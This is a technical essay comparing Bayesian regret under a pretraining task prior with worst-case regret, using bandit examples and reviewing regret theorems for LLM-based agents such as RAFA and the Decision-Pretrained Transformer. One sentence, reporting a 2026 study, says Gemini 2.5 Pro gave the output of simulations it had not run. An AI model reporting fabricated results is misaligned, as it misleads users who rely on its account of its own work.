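# Bayesian regret over a pretraining task prior and worst-case regret in a given environment

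## Regret in one environment, on average, and in the worst case

Regret measures the reward an agent loses by having to learn. It is the difference between the reward the agent can expect in an environment and what the best policy for that environment would collect over the same number of rounds. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. An environment is one fixed way the world may respond to those actions, with its own rewards. The agent does not know beforehand which environment it faces, so a policy has a separate regret for each possible environment.

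Theorists usually summarize an agent's regret across environments with one number. Bayesian regret is the average under a probability distribution over environments, called the prior. Worst-case regret is the highest regret in any of the environments. Several recent theorems about agents built on large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) bound Bayesian regret, using the distribution of pretraining tasks as the prior. An agent can have low Bayesian regret under this prior and still have very high regret in an environment that was rare in pretraining.

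### Bandits and Markov decision processes

Much of the theory of regret concerns the multi-armed bandit problem, whose name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins (2019) sets out the basic version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. In each of T rounds, an algorithm picks one of K actions, called arms, and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the algorithm. A news site choosing a headline for each new visitor has this problem, because it sees whether the visitor clicked on the headline it showed but not whether they would have clicked on another. The algorithm can learn about an arm only by picking it, at the risk of a poor reward, so every bandit algorithm compromises between exploring in this way and exploiting the arm that looks best so far.

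A Markov decision process adds a state. Each action brings a reward and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A bandit is the special case with a single state. A mistake can do lasting damage in a Markov decision process because it can lead to a state from which the agent cannot return, whereas all of a bandit's arms are available again in the next round.

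For bandits, Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, define the regret of a policy π in an environment θ in the standard way:

$$R(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_i \mu_i(\theta)-\mu_{I_t}(\theta)\Big)$$

Here μ_i(θ) is the average reward of arm i in environment θ, and I_t is the arm the policy picks in round t. The formula compares average rewards, so an agent that picks the best arm incurs no regret even if the rewards it receives are low. In a Markov decision process, regret compares the expected total rewards of whole policies.

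### Two policies in three environments

Given a prior P over a class Θ of environments, the summaries are

$$\text{Bayesian regret}=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,R(\pi,\theta),\qquad \text{worst-case regret}=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}R(\pi,\theta).$$

Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve over the class Θ, so it is a property of Θ and not of any one policy.

A small example with two arms and 100 rounds shows how these differ. Arm A gives a reward of 0.5 in every round and every environment. Arm B gives 0 in environment θ₁, 0.4 in θ₂ and 1 in θ₃, also in every round, so trying it once reveals the environment. The prior probabilities of the three environments are 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. One policy always chooses A. The other tries B in round 1 and then always chooses the arm that gives the higher reward.

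| Policy | Regret in θ₁ (P = 0.9) | Regret in θ₂ (P = 0.099) | Regret in θ₃ (P = 0.001) | Bayesian regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Try B once | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

"Always A" is about nine times better on average. No policy has lower Bayesian regret at this horizon, because trying B once adds 0.46 to the regret on average, while ignoring B adds only 0.05. Yet in θ₃ "always A" picks the wrong arm in all 100 rounds and never sees evidence that would give it a reason to switch. Its worst-case regret is a hundred times that of the policy that tries B once. The ranking by average regret also depends on the horizon. Ignoring B adds an average of 0.0005 per round, while trying it once adds 0.46 however long the run, so from 920 rounds onwards trying B is better on average too.

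The minimax regret of this class is slightly below 0.5, because a policy may randomise. Arm A gives the same reward in every environment, so the agent cannot tell the environments apart until it first picks B, and the probability q that it ever picks B is the same in all three. Its regret is therefore at least 0.5q in θ₁ and at least 50(1 − q) in θ₃. These lower bounds are equal, at about 0.495, when q = 100/101. An agent can achieve this regret by choosing at random before the first round, trying B with probability 100/101 and otherwise always playing A.

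An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so a bound on worst-case regret also bounds Bayesian regret for every prior over the same class. The converse is false, as the first row of the table shows.

### What each guarantee fixes

Regret depends on three sources of randomness: the draw of the environment, the rewards during a run, and any random choices the policy makes. In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) average over all three to get Bayesian regret. They also use "individual regret", which fixes the environment and averages over the other two. The wider literature mostly calls this frequentist regret. Some papers, including *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020), treat "frequentist" and "worst-case" as synonyms, which is harmless as long as the bound holds for every environment in the class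 at once.

Even worst-case regret averages over the randomness within a run. The randomised policy above has a worst-case regret of 0.495, but one run in 101 never tries B, and in θ₃ such a run has the full regret of 50. A guarantee about single runs requires a bound that holds with high probability.

Worst-case regret also depends on the choice of environment class, and Bayesian regret on the choice of prior. If θ₃ is removed from the table, "always A" has a worst-case regret of zero. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the Bayesian setting as one in which the environment is drawn from the prior and the designer knows that prior. *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) points out that the non-informative priors common for Gaussian rewards are often improper, meaning that their total mass is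 infinite, and that Bayesian regret is then undefined.

### Where the criteria and posterior sampling come from

Both criteria come from mid-century statistics. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, recounts that Abraham Wald proposed in 1939 that a statistician who does not use a prior should choose the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, presented both Bayes solutions, which minimise the average risk under a prior, and minimax solutions, which minimise the maximum risk. Wald's minimax rule used outright losses. Leonard Savage's review of the book, *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), instead measured loss from the best that any act could have earned in the same state of the world, which is now called regret. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, found the word "regret" "charged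 with emotion" and kept to "loss". The same book shows why the baseline matters with the example of a ladder that may be defective. The owner can replace it at a cost of 1, or use it, gaining 1 if it is sound and losing 10 if it is not. Someone who minimises the greatest outright loss throws the ladder away whatever the tests suggest. If loss is measured from the best act in each state, discarding a sound ladder counts as a loss of 2, and evidence can change the decision.

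Posterior sampling is older than either criterion. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, saw no objection to using even a little data to guide an action that must be taken before more can be collected. Thompson (1935) returned to the problem, using treatments with unknown failure rates and a prior under which all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Thompson proposed giving each treatment a share of cases equal to the current probability that it is the better one. Thompson showed that if treatment 1 is better with probability P, the risk of wrongly assigning treatment 1 and the risk of wrongly assigning treatment 2 are both P(1 − P) under this rule.

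In its modern form the algorithm, which bandit researchers call Thompson sampling, repeats three steps:

1. Update the prior by Bayes' rule on all the actions and rewards so far. The result is the posterior.
2. Draw one environment at random from the posterior.
3. Pick the arm that is best in that environment, and observe the reward.

In a Markov decision process, the agent typically draws an environment from the posterior, follows that environment's optimal policy for a whole episode, and then draws again. The agent needs no separate exploration rule because it picks each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best.

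How much exploration this produces depends on the prior. In the example with arms A and B, the agent tries B only after drawing θ₃. The probability of drawing θ₃ is 0.001 in each round, and it stays there until the agent tries B, because playing A doesn't change the posterior. Over 100 rounds, the chance that the agent ever tries B is less than one in ten. Its Bayesian regret is only about 0.09, but its regret in θ₃ is about 47.6 out of a possible 50.

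### Why growth like √T counts as good

An agent that never learns loses about the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the horizon T. For example, "Always A" in θ₃ has a regret of 0.5T. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means that the average regret per round tends to zero.

The usual benchmark for regret over T rounds is growth proportional to √T. Bubeck and Liu proved that posterior sampling with K arms has a Bayesian regret of at most 14√(KT) for any prior over reward distributions between 0 and 1. With two arms, that is an average loss of at most about 0.2 per round over 10,000 rounds, and 0.02 over a million. They also note that for some priors every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20, so no algorithm can improve on the √T rate across all priors. For the 100 rounds of the example, the upper bound is 198, which is more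 than any policy could lose. Bounds of this type are informative only at longer horizons.

The √T rate comes from arms that are nearly tied. If the average rewards of two arms differ by Δ, it takes on the order of 1/Δ² tries to tell which is better. When Δ is about 1/√T, the whole run of T tries is barely long enough to tell them apart. An agent that picks the wrong arm half the time then loses ΔT/2, which is of order √T. When the gap is wider, each mistake loses more reward, but the agent needs fewer tries to find the better arm.

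In an environment with a fixed gap Δ, regret can grow far more slowly than √T. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues, 2023) cites the classical frequentist bound of order K log(T)/Δ, which grows without limit as Δ shrinks. The paper also proves logarithmic bounds on Bayesian regret for an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible reward under the posterior. The constants in these bounds depend on the prior and the gaps it generates, and the improvement over √T bounds is clearest when those gaps are large. A √T bound on Bayesian regret is therefore safe to use in general but pessimistic for many priors.

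### In-context learning as implicit posterior sampling

In in-context learning, a language model adapts to a task using information in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. For example, the model may choose the next arm better if its prompt includes a record of past arms and rewards.

Training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the best action can produce posterior sampling. Suppose each training example is made by drawing a task at random from some distribution, recording a history of actions and rewards in that task, and labelling the history with the task's best action. The transformer's average log loss is lowest when the probability it gives each action equals the probability that this action is best given the history. This is the posterior probability under the distribution of training tasks, which is called the pretraining task prior. An agent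 that samples its next action from these probabilities is doing posterior sampling, even though neither a prior nor Bayes' rule was programmed in.

The argument describes a perfect minimiser. A real network only approximates one, and the approximation is likely to be weakest on histories that training rarely produced, because errors there add almost nothing to the average loss. Ordinary text also isn't labelled with the best action. The regret theorems for LLM agents therefore have to assume that a general-purpose language model matches posterior sampling.

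## What the regret theorems for LLM agents prove

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, make an assumption of this kind about RAFA, an agent that wraps an existing language model in a loop of prompts, and prove that its Bayesian regret grows no faster than √T. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a small transformer from scratch on tasks they chose, and prove that under ideal conditions it behaves exactly like posterior sampling. Both regret bounds average over a prior, but only the prior in the second paper can be written down.

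### How RAFA works

RAFA treats its task as a Markov decision process described in text. It keeps a memory of the states, actions and rewards so far, and at each step it runs the same routine:

1. It prompts the language model with the memory to play two parts: a "Model" that predicts the next state after an action, and a "Critic" that estimates the future reward.
2. A further prompt proposes candidate actions. The Model predicts where each one leads, and the agent repeats this from the predicted states until it has plans several steps long.
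3. The agent takes the first action of the plan that the Critic scores highest, and discards the rest of the plan.
4. It adds the result to the memory and plans again from the new state.

The agent adds new records to its prompts only when a switching condition is met, such as an unexpected reward, so that its policy does not change with every observation.

In the Game of 24, where players make 24 from four numbers, RAFA with OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 93% of the puzzles, against 81% for a tree search without the learning step. On 134 simulated household tasks it succeeded in 99%, against 93% for the best rival method. These success rates on fixed sets of tasks do not test the theorem, which concerns an average over the model's prior. The theorem also covers an idealised RAFA, which has a near-perfect planner and a different switching condition from the tested version. The idealised version updates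 its prompts only when its uncertainty about the environment, measured by the entropy of its posterior, has fallen by more than log 2, which is one bit.

### The regret and the central assumption

Liu and colleagues define regret as

$$\mathfrak{R}(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(V^{\pi^*}_{\theta^*}(s_t)-V^{\pi_t}_{\theta^*}(s_t)\Big)\right]$$

Here θ* is the true environment, π* is the best policy for it, and π_t is the agent's policy at step t. V is the expected future reward from the current state s_t, with a reward n steps ahead weighted by γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The comparison starts from whatever state the agent has reached, which matters when mistakes are irreversible. The expectation is over both the randomness of the run and the draw of θ* from a prior P₀. Averaging over the prior makes this a Bayesian regret.

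The main assumption is posterior alignment. Given any record D of past interaction, and any state s and action a, the language model's prediction of the next state s′ and reward r must equal the Bayesian one:

$$P^{\text{LLM}}(s',r\mid D,s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P(\cdot\mid D)}\big[P_\theta(s',r\mid s,a)\big]$$

The right-hand side averages the predictions of all environments, weighting each by its environment's posterior probability. In the earlier example with arms A and B, a model with no observations of B must assign probability 0.9 to a reward of 0 from B, 0.099 to a reward of 0.4, and 0.001 to a reward of 1.

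The theorem requires the true environment to be drawn from P₀, the same prior that underlies the language model's predictions.

To support posterior alignment, Liu and colleagues show that language models predict better when the prompt contains more examples. GPT-4, for instance, learned from six examples that one arm of a 100-armed bandit reveals which arm is best. This is evidence that the model learns in context, but posterior alignment is a much stronger condition, because many learning rules improve with data without matching Bayes' rule for any prior.

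### Two further assumptions, and an example that breaks them

The basic version of RAFA plans against the average of the possible environments instead of drawing one, as a posterior sampler would, so it has no reason to explore. In the two-arm example, B's average reward under the prior is about 0.04, so RAFA always chooses A, whose reward is 0.5. It learns nothing from A, and its Bayesian regret grows in proportion to T.

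This does not contradict the theorem, because a condition called concentrability excludes the example. The condition compares the model's squared prediction error on the actions the best policy would take with its squared error on the actions the agent takes. The average ratio must stay below a finite number κ². In environment θ₃, the model's predictions are perfect for A, the action the agent takes, but badly wrong for B, the best action, so the ratio is infinite. Concentrability therefore excludes the case in which an agent is ignorant only about actions it never tries.

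Liu and colleagues also analyse two variants that do not need concentrability. One adds a bonus to the reward of informative actions. The other uses posterior sampling, which requires a mechanism that can draw whole environments from the language model's posterior. They assume such a mechanism exists and suggest approximating it by prompting the model with random resamples of its memory.

All three versions still need a regularity assumption because the agent acts on old data between updates. The information available from any action must not shrink by more than a constant factor, 4η, as long as the posterior entropy has fallen by no more than one bit. The two-arm example shows what happens without this assumption. The bonus makes B look worth at least 0.85, so the agent tries it and sees at once which environment it is in. But the prior entropy is only 0.33 nats, about half a bit, so the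 entropy can never fall far enough to trigger an update, and the idealised agent goes on choosing B forever. In θ₁, where B gives no reward, it loses 0.5 in every round. The switching condition from the Game of 24 experiment, an unexpected reward, would avoid this problem, but the proof does not cover it.

### Reading the bound

Under posterior alignment, regularity and concentrability, the basic version of RAFA satisfies

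$$\mathfrak{R}(T)=\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(\kappa+1)L\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[H_0-H_T]}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{T}+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}T+\frac{L\,\mathbb{E}[H_0-H_T]}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | How much worse the model may predict along the best policy's path than along the agent's own |
| L | An upper limit on the size of a reward plus the future value |
| 1/(1 − γ) | The effective planning horizon, which is 10 steps when γ = 0.9 |
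| E[H₀ − H_T] | The expected fall in posterior entropy over T steps |
| ε | The error of the planner |

The middle term is linear in T, so the √T rate requires a planner whose error shrinks like 1/√T. A planner that works through every state and action can achieve this with a modest lookahead. With γ = 0.9 and L = 10, looking ahead 67 steps reduces the error to 0.01, which is small enough for 10,000 steps. RAFA's experiments use a tree search that considers only a few candidate actions at each state. This search doesn't guarantee such a small error, since the best action may not be among the candidates.

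Pretraining affects the regret bound through the entropy factor. If the pretrained model starts with little uncertainty about its environment, H₀ is low and there is less to learn. For a class of environments with a linear structure and d unknown parameters, the entropy falls by at most order d log T, so the regret bound is of order √(d³T), up to logarithms and the factors κ + 1 and 1/(1 − γ).

An environment with prior probability p contributes −p log p to H₀, so adding a rare environment to the prior hardly changes the entropy term in the bound, whatever the agent would do there. In the example, θ₃ contributes 0.007 of the total of 0.33.

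### Replacing posterior alignment with pretraining

Liu and colleagues also derive approximate alignment from an account of pretraining. They suppose that the training set contains N independent records. To make each one, the trainer draws an environment from P₀, runs some policy in it, and stores the history up to a random moment along with what happened next. They also suppose that some network in the class F of possible networks predicts perfectly, and that training finds the network in F that gives the data the highest likelihood. The regret bound then gains an extra term of order

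$$\zeta L\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}\;T$$

and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |F| is the number of networks in the class, and ζ measures how much more often the agent meets a given history than the training data do.

The extra term is linear in T. It vanishes as N grows, but a deployed model has a fixed N, so over a long enough run this term exceeds the √T term and the bound is no longer sublinear. The pretraining set would have to grow in proportion to the horizon for the extra term to grow no faster than √T.

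The constants are also very large. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log|F| of about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. Even with a trillion training records and the smallest possible ζ, the extra term exceeds the most an agent could lose per step, so the result guarantees nothing at that size. This is no evidence that such a model predicts badly, because bounds that count networks this way are usually far too pessimistic for large models.

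The coverage factor ζ is a more serious problem. Suppose the pretraining data came from a policy that chose randomly between two actions at each step. Any particular sequence of 20 actions then has a probability of about one in a million. RAFA picks its actions deterministically, so once its prompt contains 20 steps, ζ is over a million, and it doubles with each further step. Liu and colleagues assume ζ is finite, which it is for any fixed horizon, but it may grow exponentially with the horizon.

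### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee and colleagues train their model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer or DPT, in the way the previous section described, on histories labelled with the task's best action. They draw the tasks from an explicit distribution, and each label gives the best action for one chosen state. The network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j}-\log M(a^*\mid s,D_j)$$

where D_j is the first j steps of the history, s is the chosen state and a* is the label. It thus learns to name the best action after histories of every length.

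In the main bandit experiment, the tasks have five arms with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the histories run to 500 rounds. Training does not reward exploration, but when the trained network samples its actions from its own predictions, its regret over 200 new tasks matches that of Thompson sampling and another standard algorithm. The network can also learn structure that is not described to it. When the arms' rewards depended linearly on a few hidden features, it explored almost as efficiently as an algorithm given those features, even though its training histories came from an algorithm that did not use them.

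Their theorem has two conditions, the first of which (Assumption 1) is that the network's predictions equal the true conditional probabilities under the training distribution for every possible history. They justify this assumption by showing that the average squared error tends to zero as the training set grows. But rare histories hardly affect that average, and Assumption 1 covers them too.

The other condition, compliance, is that whoever generated the histories chose actions using only what the history shows. An expert who already knows the task violates it, because the expert's choices reveal the answer. A network trained on such histories learns to treat frequent actions as good ones.

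Markov decision processes also require a change to the training. In a corridor where the goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end, an agent that samples a fresh action at each step will wander back and forth, while a posterior sampler draws one goal and walks to it. Lee and colleagues get this second behaviour by also showing the network earlier states in the episode, labelled with their best actions. In use, the agent's own earlier actions replace these labels, so after one step left the network continues left. Their experiments omit the labelled states, and they describe training without them as an approximation.

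Theorem 1 states that, under these conditions, the DPT produces each possible sequence of states and actions with the same probability as posterior sampling under the training distribution. Unlike the regret bounds, this equivalence holds in every environment, so the DPT has the same expected regret as posterior sampling in each one, whether low or high. Trained on the two-arm example, a perfect DPT would have a regret of about 47.6 out of 50 in θ₃, as posterior sampling does.

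Lee and colleagues use the equivalence to derive two bounds on expected regret, averaged over test tasks. For K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the bound is of order H^{3/2}S√(AK), up to logarithms, multiplied by a factor for any shift between the training and test distributions. For bandits with d hidden features, it is of order d√K.

### Whose prior the average uses

A few lines of code define the DPT's prior, so anyone can see how likely a given bandit is under it and tell how relevant the average regret is to an environment they care about.

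The training text of a commercial language model is not a sample of decision problems with known probabilities. Even the model's developer could not state the probability it implies for, say, a database in which one command deletes the backups. If the model's predictions match those of a Bayesian with some prior, later training that changes the predictions must also change the prior, and instructions in a prompt can have a similar effect. For RAFA running on GPT-4, the theorem therefore assumes that a prior P₀ exists, but nobody can inspect it. A Bayesian regret bound under an unknown prior is hard to refute by experiment, because an agent can fail completely in one environment without violating the bound if that environment had a tiny probability under the prior.

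In *A Principled Framework for Knowledge-enhanced Large Language Model*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapt RAFA's analysis to an agent that answers questions by repeatedly querying a knowledge base. Their regret is also Bayesian. They assume that the pretraining data have the same distribution as the knowledge in the database and, separately, that the model performs posterior inference. Either assumption could fail without the other, since a model might update perfectly from a prior that does not fit the world, or have a suitable prior and update it badly.

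In 2025 Tomoya Wakayama and Taiji Suzuki narrowed the theoretical gap on the second point by bounding how far a simplified transformer, trained on finite data from a mixture of tasks, falls short of the Bayesian predictor. Their bound is still an average over tasks. It also concerns prediction error, so it doesn't by itself limit the regret of an agent that acts on the predictions.

### Whether trained models behave like Bayesians

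In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (October 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues tested trained DPTs and two variants of their own. A model passed if at least one prior could account for its choices. They derived two properties that every such model must have.

Irrelevant details of the history should not affect an agent's choices. In a bandit with Gaussian or Bernoulli (win-or-lose) rewards, only the number of times the agent has tried each arm and the arm's total reward matter. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the histories while keeping these counts and totals fixed, either by sorting the rounds by reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with new values that had the same sum. They compared each model's action probabilities before and after the change, using 5,000 environments for each test. All three models failed at every history length, in Gaussian, Bernoulli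 and linear bandits.

These failures are statistically reliable, but the differences behind the tiny p-values may still be small. The altered histories are also unusual. Rewards that rise steadily from the first round to the last almost never occur in training, and in the replacement test the new rewards vary more than the originals. The tests still refute Assumption 1 as written, because it covers every history, but they are weaker evidence about how the models act on ordinary histories. The order of rounds is not the only cause, since two of the networks still failed the replacement test after Chen and colleagues rebuilt them so that order could not affect them.

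The other property, called the martingale property, is that a Bayesian cannot expect its beliefs to change in a predictable direction. If a model simulates possible future rounds and updates on each one, its action probabilities, averaged over those futures, should equal the ones it started with. Testing this requires a model that predicts rewards as well as actions, which is why Chen and colleagues built their variants.

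The test is flawed for one variant, DPT′, because even an exact posterior sampler trained on its labels would fail. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward. Suppose that arm A pays out half the time, and that arm B pays out either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. A posterior sampler picks B with probability 0.5. But in DPT′'s training data, B appears as the label only in environments where it is the better arm, so a perfect DPT′ predicts that B will pay out 90% of the time, although its average across environments is 50%. If DPT′ updates on futures it generates this way, its average probability of picking B rises from 0.5 to 0.66 after one round.

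The other variant, GDPT, does not have this bias, because it learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. It failed all the martingale tests in Gaussian and linear bandits. In Bernoulli bandits it failed every test that started from a prepared history, and 13 of the 15 that started from a history it had collected itself. Yet its regret in Gaussian bandits closely follows that of Thompson sampling. Low average regret is therefore poor evidence that a model is a posterior sampler, as expected, since other algorithms also achieve low regret without sampling from any posterior. A model that violates the assumption loses the theorem's guarantee, but it may still perform well.

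These networks are tiny, with four layers each. The evidence on large language models is more mixed. Chen and colleagues recount that Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Christopher Holmes found in 2024 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models violated the martingale property on synthetic prediction tasks. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that performance depends heavily on whether a model can reason before it answers. In their main test, a model must identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments, given the prior and the probability of every result. Without reasoning, all five models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein than an exact Bayesian. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior. When the probabilities had no closed formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported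 the output of simulations it had not run. Given a tool for running code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian's performance.

This is good evidence that current models can do Bayesian updating when the problem is fully specified. The researchers supplied the prior in the prompt, so the result is not evidence about the pretraining prior. The models also worked out the posterior explicitly, whereas posterior alignment concerns a model's predictions about an environment whose rules nobody has stated.

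Another of their results casts doubt on whether RAFA satisfies posterior alignment, which requires all its predictions to fit a single distribution over environments. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers were consistent, for example whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to one. Within one conversation, the two newer models were mostly consistent. When each question went to a separate conversation, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent in almost every test. RAFA gets its predictions, scores and candidate actions from separate prompts, although these share a memory, which may make the answers more consistent.

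In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) conclude from such evidence that designers should stop relying on the language model to be Bayesian. They would put the Bayesian part in a separate controller that decides which model or tool to call. For a coding agent, the controller might hold a probability that the current code passes its tests, revise it after each warning or review, and run another check only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Such a controller can apply Bayes' rule exactly, from a prior that its designers chose and can inspect. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that it may still misjudge how reliable its tools are, or count the same evidence twice when two tools make the same mistake. Even without these faults, the controller's regret guarantee would average over its designers' prior, so the guarantee would be weakest in the situations they thought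 least likely.

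## How large regret can be in a rare environment when the average is small

The protection that an average guarantee gives in an environment depends on the environment's prior probability. Bayesian regret is a sum with one term for each environment: its prior probability times the agent's regret in it. No term is negative, because no policy can expect to collect more than the best policy for that environment. A single term therefore cannot exceed the sum, and for an environment θ with prior probability p,

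$$p\,R(\pi,\theta)\le \text{Bayesian regret},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi,\theta)\le\frac{\text{Bayesian regret}}{p}.$$

If an agent has a Bayesian regret of 20 over 10,000 rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, its regret in an environment with prior probability p is at most 20/p. This bound is 40 when p is 1/2 and 2,000 when p is 1/100. When p is one in a million, the bound is 20 million, which is uninformative because regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000. The same is true whenever p is below the Bayesian regret per round, which is 0.002 here.

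### Sets of environments

The same argument works for sets. Environments in which the agent's regret is at least r contribute at least r times their combined probability to the average, so

$$P\big(R(\pi,\theta)\ge r\big)\le\frac{\text{Bayesian regret}}{r}.$$

By Markov's inequality, environments with a regret of 1,000 or more can make up at most 2% of the prior in the example, but the inequality doesn't identify which environments those are.

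Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, prove a Bayesian regret bound of order √T, up to logarithms, for posterior sampling in Markov decision processes that restart after a fixed number of steps. To get from this average to particular environments, they divide the bound by the prior probability of a set of environments. This shows that regret within any set of nonzero probability almost certainly grows more slowly than T^α, for every α above 1/2. They conclude that the prior need not be right, as long as the true environment is not impossible under it.

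If Bayesian regret grows sublinearly in the number of rounds T, regret per round goes to zero in every environment with prior probability p > 0, but the bound for a rare environment can take very many rounds to become informative. Bubeck and Liu proved a Bayesian regret bound of 14√(KT) for bandits with K arms. Dividing it by p bounds the regret in a given environment, but this improves on the trivial bound of T only when T exceeds 196K/p². With two arms and p equal to one in a million, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

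With a continuous prior, every single environment has probability zero, so the inequality applies only to sets of environments. Regret can still be low in an environment with probability zero. Osband and colleagues tested posterior sampling in RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming against the current often fails but leads to the largest reward. Their prior was spread over all possible transition probabilities, so RiverSwim itself had probability zero. Over 10,000 steps, posterior sampling had a regret of about 69, compared with 1,260 for another algorithm with a similar theoretical bound. The set of environments close to RiverSwim has positive probability, and what the agent learns about them also applies to RiverSwim. The inequality does not account for such similarities, so its bound can be far too high where they exist.

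### A bound for every prior, with a different agent each time

With two arms and a million rounds, Bubeck and Liu's bound on Bayesian regret is about 19,800. An agent fails completely if it gets no reward while the other arm gives 1 in every round, and its regret is then one million. By Markov's inequality, the bound allows complete failure on up to about 2% of the prior (19,800/1,000,000).

Some agents that satisfy the bound do fail this way. Suppose that arm A pays 1 and arm B pays 0 with probability 0.981, and that the payments are reversed with probability 0.019. An agent that always picks A has a Bayesian regret of 0.019 × 1,000,000 = 19,000, which is below 19,800, but it earns nothing in the less likely environment. Posterior sampling loses at most 1 in either environment, because its first reward reveals which one it is in. Both agents satisfy the bound, so the bound alone doesn't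 determine regret in the rare environment, which also depends on the algorithm.

Bubeck and Liu's theorem holds for every prior, which can sound like a guarantee for every environment. Written out in full, it is

$$\text{for every prior }P:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[R(\mathrm{TS}_P,\theta)\big]\le 14\sqrt{KT},$$

where TS_P is posterior sampling that starts from the prior P. The letter P appears twice. A change of prior changes the weights in the average, and it also changes the agent.

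The theorem does not guarantee that an agent's regret in a particular environment θ is below 14√(KT). It does give that bound for a prior that puts all its probability on θ, because the average under that prior is the regret in θ. But an agent with that prior knows from the start that it is in θ, so its low regret is no evidence about an agent that initially gave θ a probability of one in a million. Using that prior also means choosing it after θ, whereas a worst-case guarantee requires the algorithm, including its prior, to be fixed first and the bound to then hold in every environment. For an agent built on a language model, pretraining has already fixed the prior by the time anyone asks about θ.

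### Three agents and one rare environment

A variant of the earlier two-arm example shows how much larger regret in a single environment can be than the average. Arm A always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm B gives 0 in the common environment and 1 in the rare one, which has a prior probability of p = 10⁻⁶. The run lasts T = 10,000 rounds. The learner can identify the environment by trying B once, but learns nothing about it from A.

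**Posterior sampling** picks B only when it draws the rare environment. Until it has tried B, that happens with probability p in each round, so the chance that it has not tried B by the end of round t is (1 − p)^t. In the rare environment it loses 1/2 in each round up to that first try, and its expected regret is

$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-p)^t=\frac{(1-p)\big(1-(1-p)^T\big)}{2p}\approx 4{,}975.$$

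About 99% of runs never try B and lose the full 5,000. The other 1% find B at some point along the way and lose about half as much on average. In the common environment, the agent loses 1/2 if it ever tries B, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^T ≈ 0.00995, so its regret is about 0.004975. The Bayesian regret is

$$(1-10^{-6})\times 0.004975+10^{-6}\times 4{,}975\approx 0.00995.$$

The Bayes-optimal agent, which has the lowest possible Bayesian regret, never tries B. If it did, it would almost certainly lose 1/2, for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining at most 5,000. Its regret is zero in the common environment and 10,000 × 1/2 = 5,000 in the rare one, so its Bayesian regret is 10⁻⁶ × 5,000 = 0.005.

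An agent that tries B once, in the first round, loses 1/2 in the common environment. In the rare environment, it picks the best arm from the start and loses nothing. Its Bayesian regret is just under 0.5.

| Agent | Regret in the common environment | Regret in the rare environment | Bayesian regret | Bayesian regret divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 0.005 | 4,975 | 0.00995 | 9,950 |
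| Bayes-optimal (always A) | 0 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| Try B once | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 500,000 |

The agent that tries B once has at least 50 times the average regret of either other agent, but it is the only one of the three that avoids large regret in the rare environment. The Bayes-optimal agent's regret there equals its Bayesian regret divided by p, so the general upper bound of Bayesian regret divided by p cannot be improved.

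Dividing posterior sampling's Bayesian regret by p, the prior probability of the rare environment, gives twice its actual regret there, because half of the Bayesian regret comes from the common environment. The two environments contribute equally because, as Thompson showed, posterior sampling is as likely to wrongly pick A as to wrongly pick B. Its regret in the rare environment is exactly its Bayesian regret divided by 2p whenever there are two environments with different best arms and the same gap between the arms.

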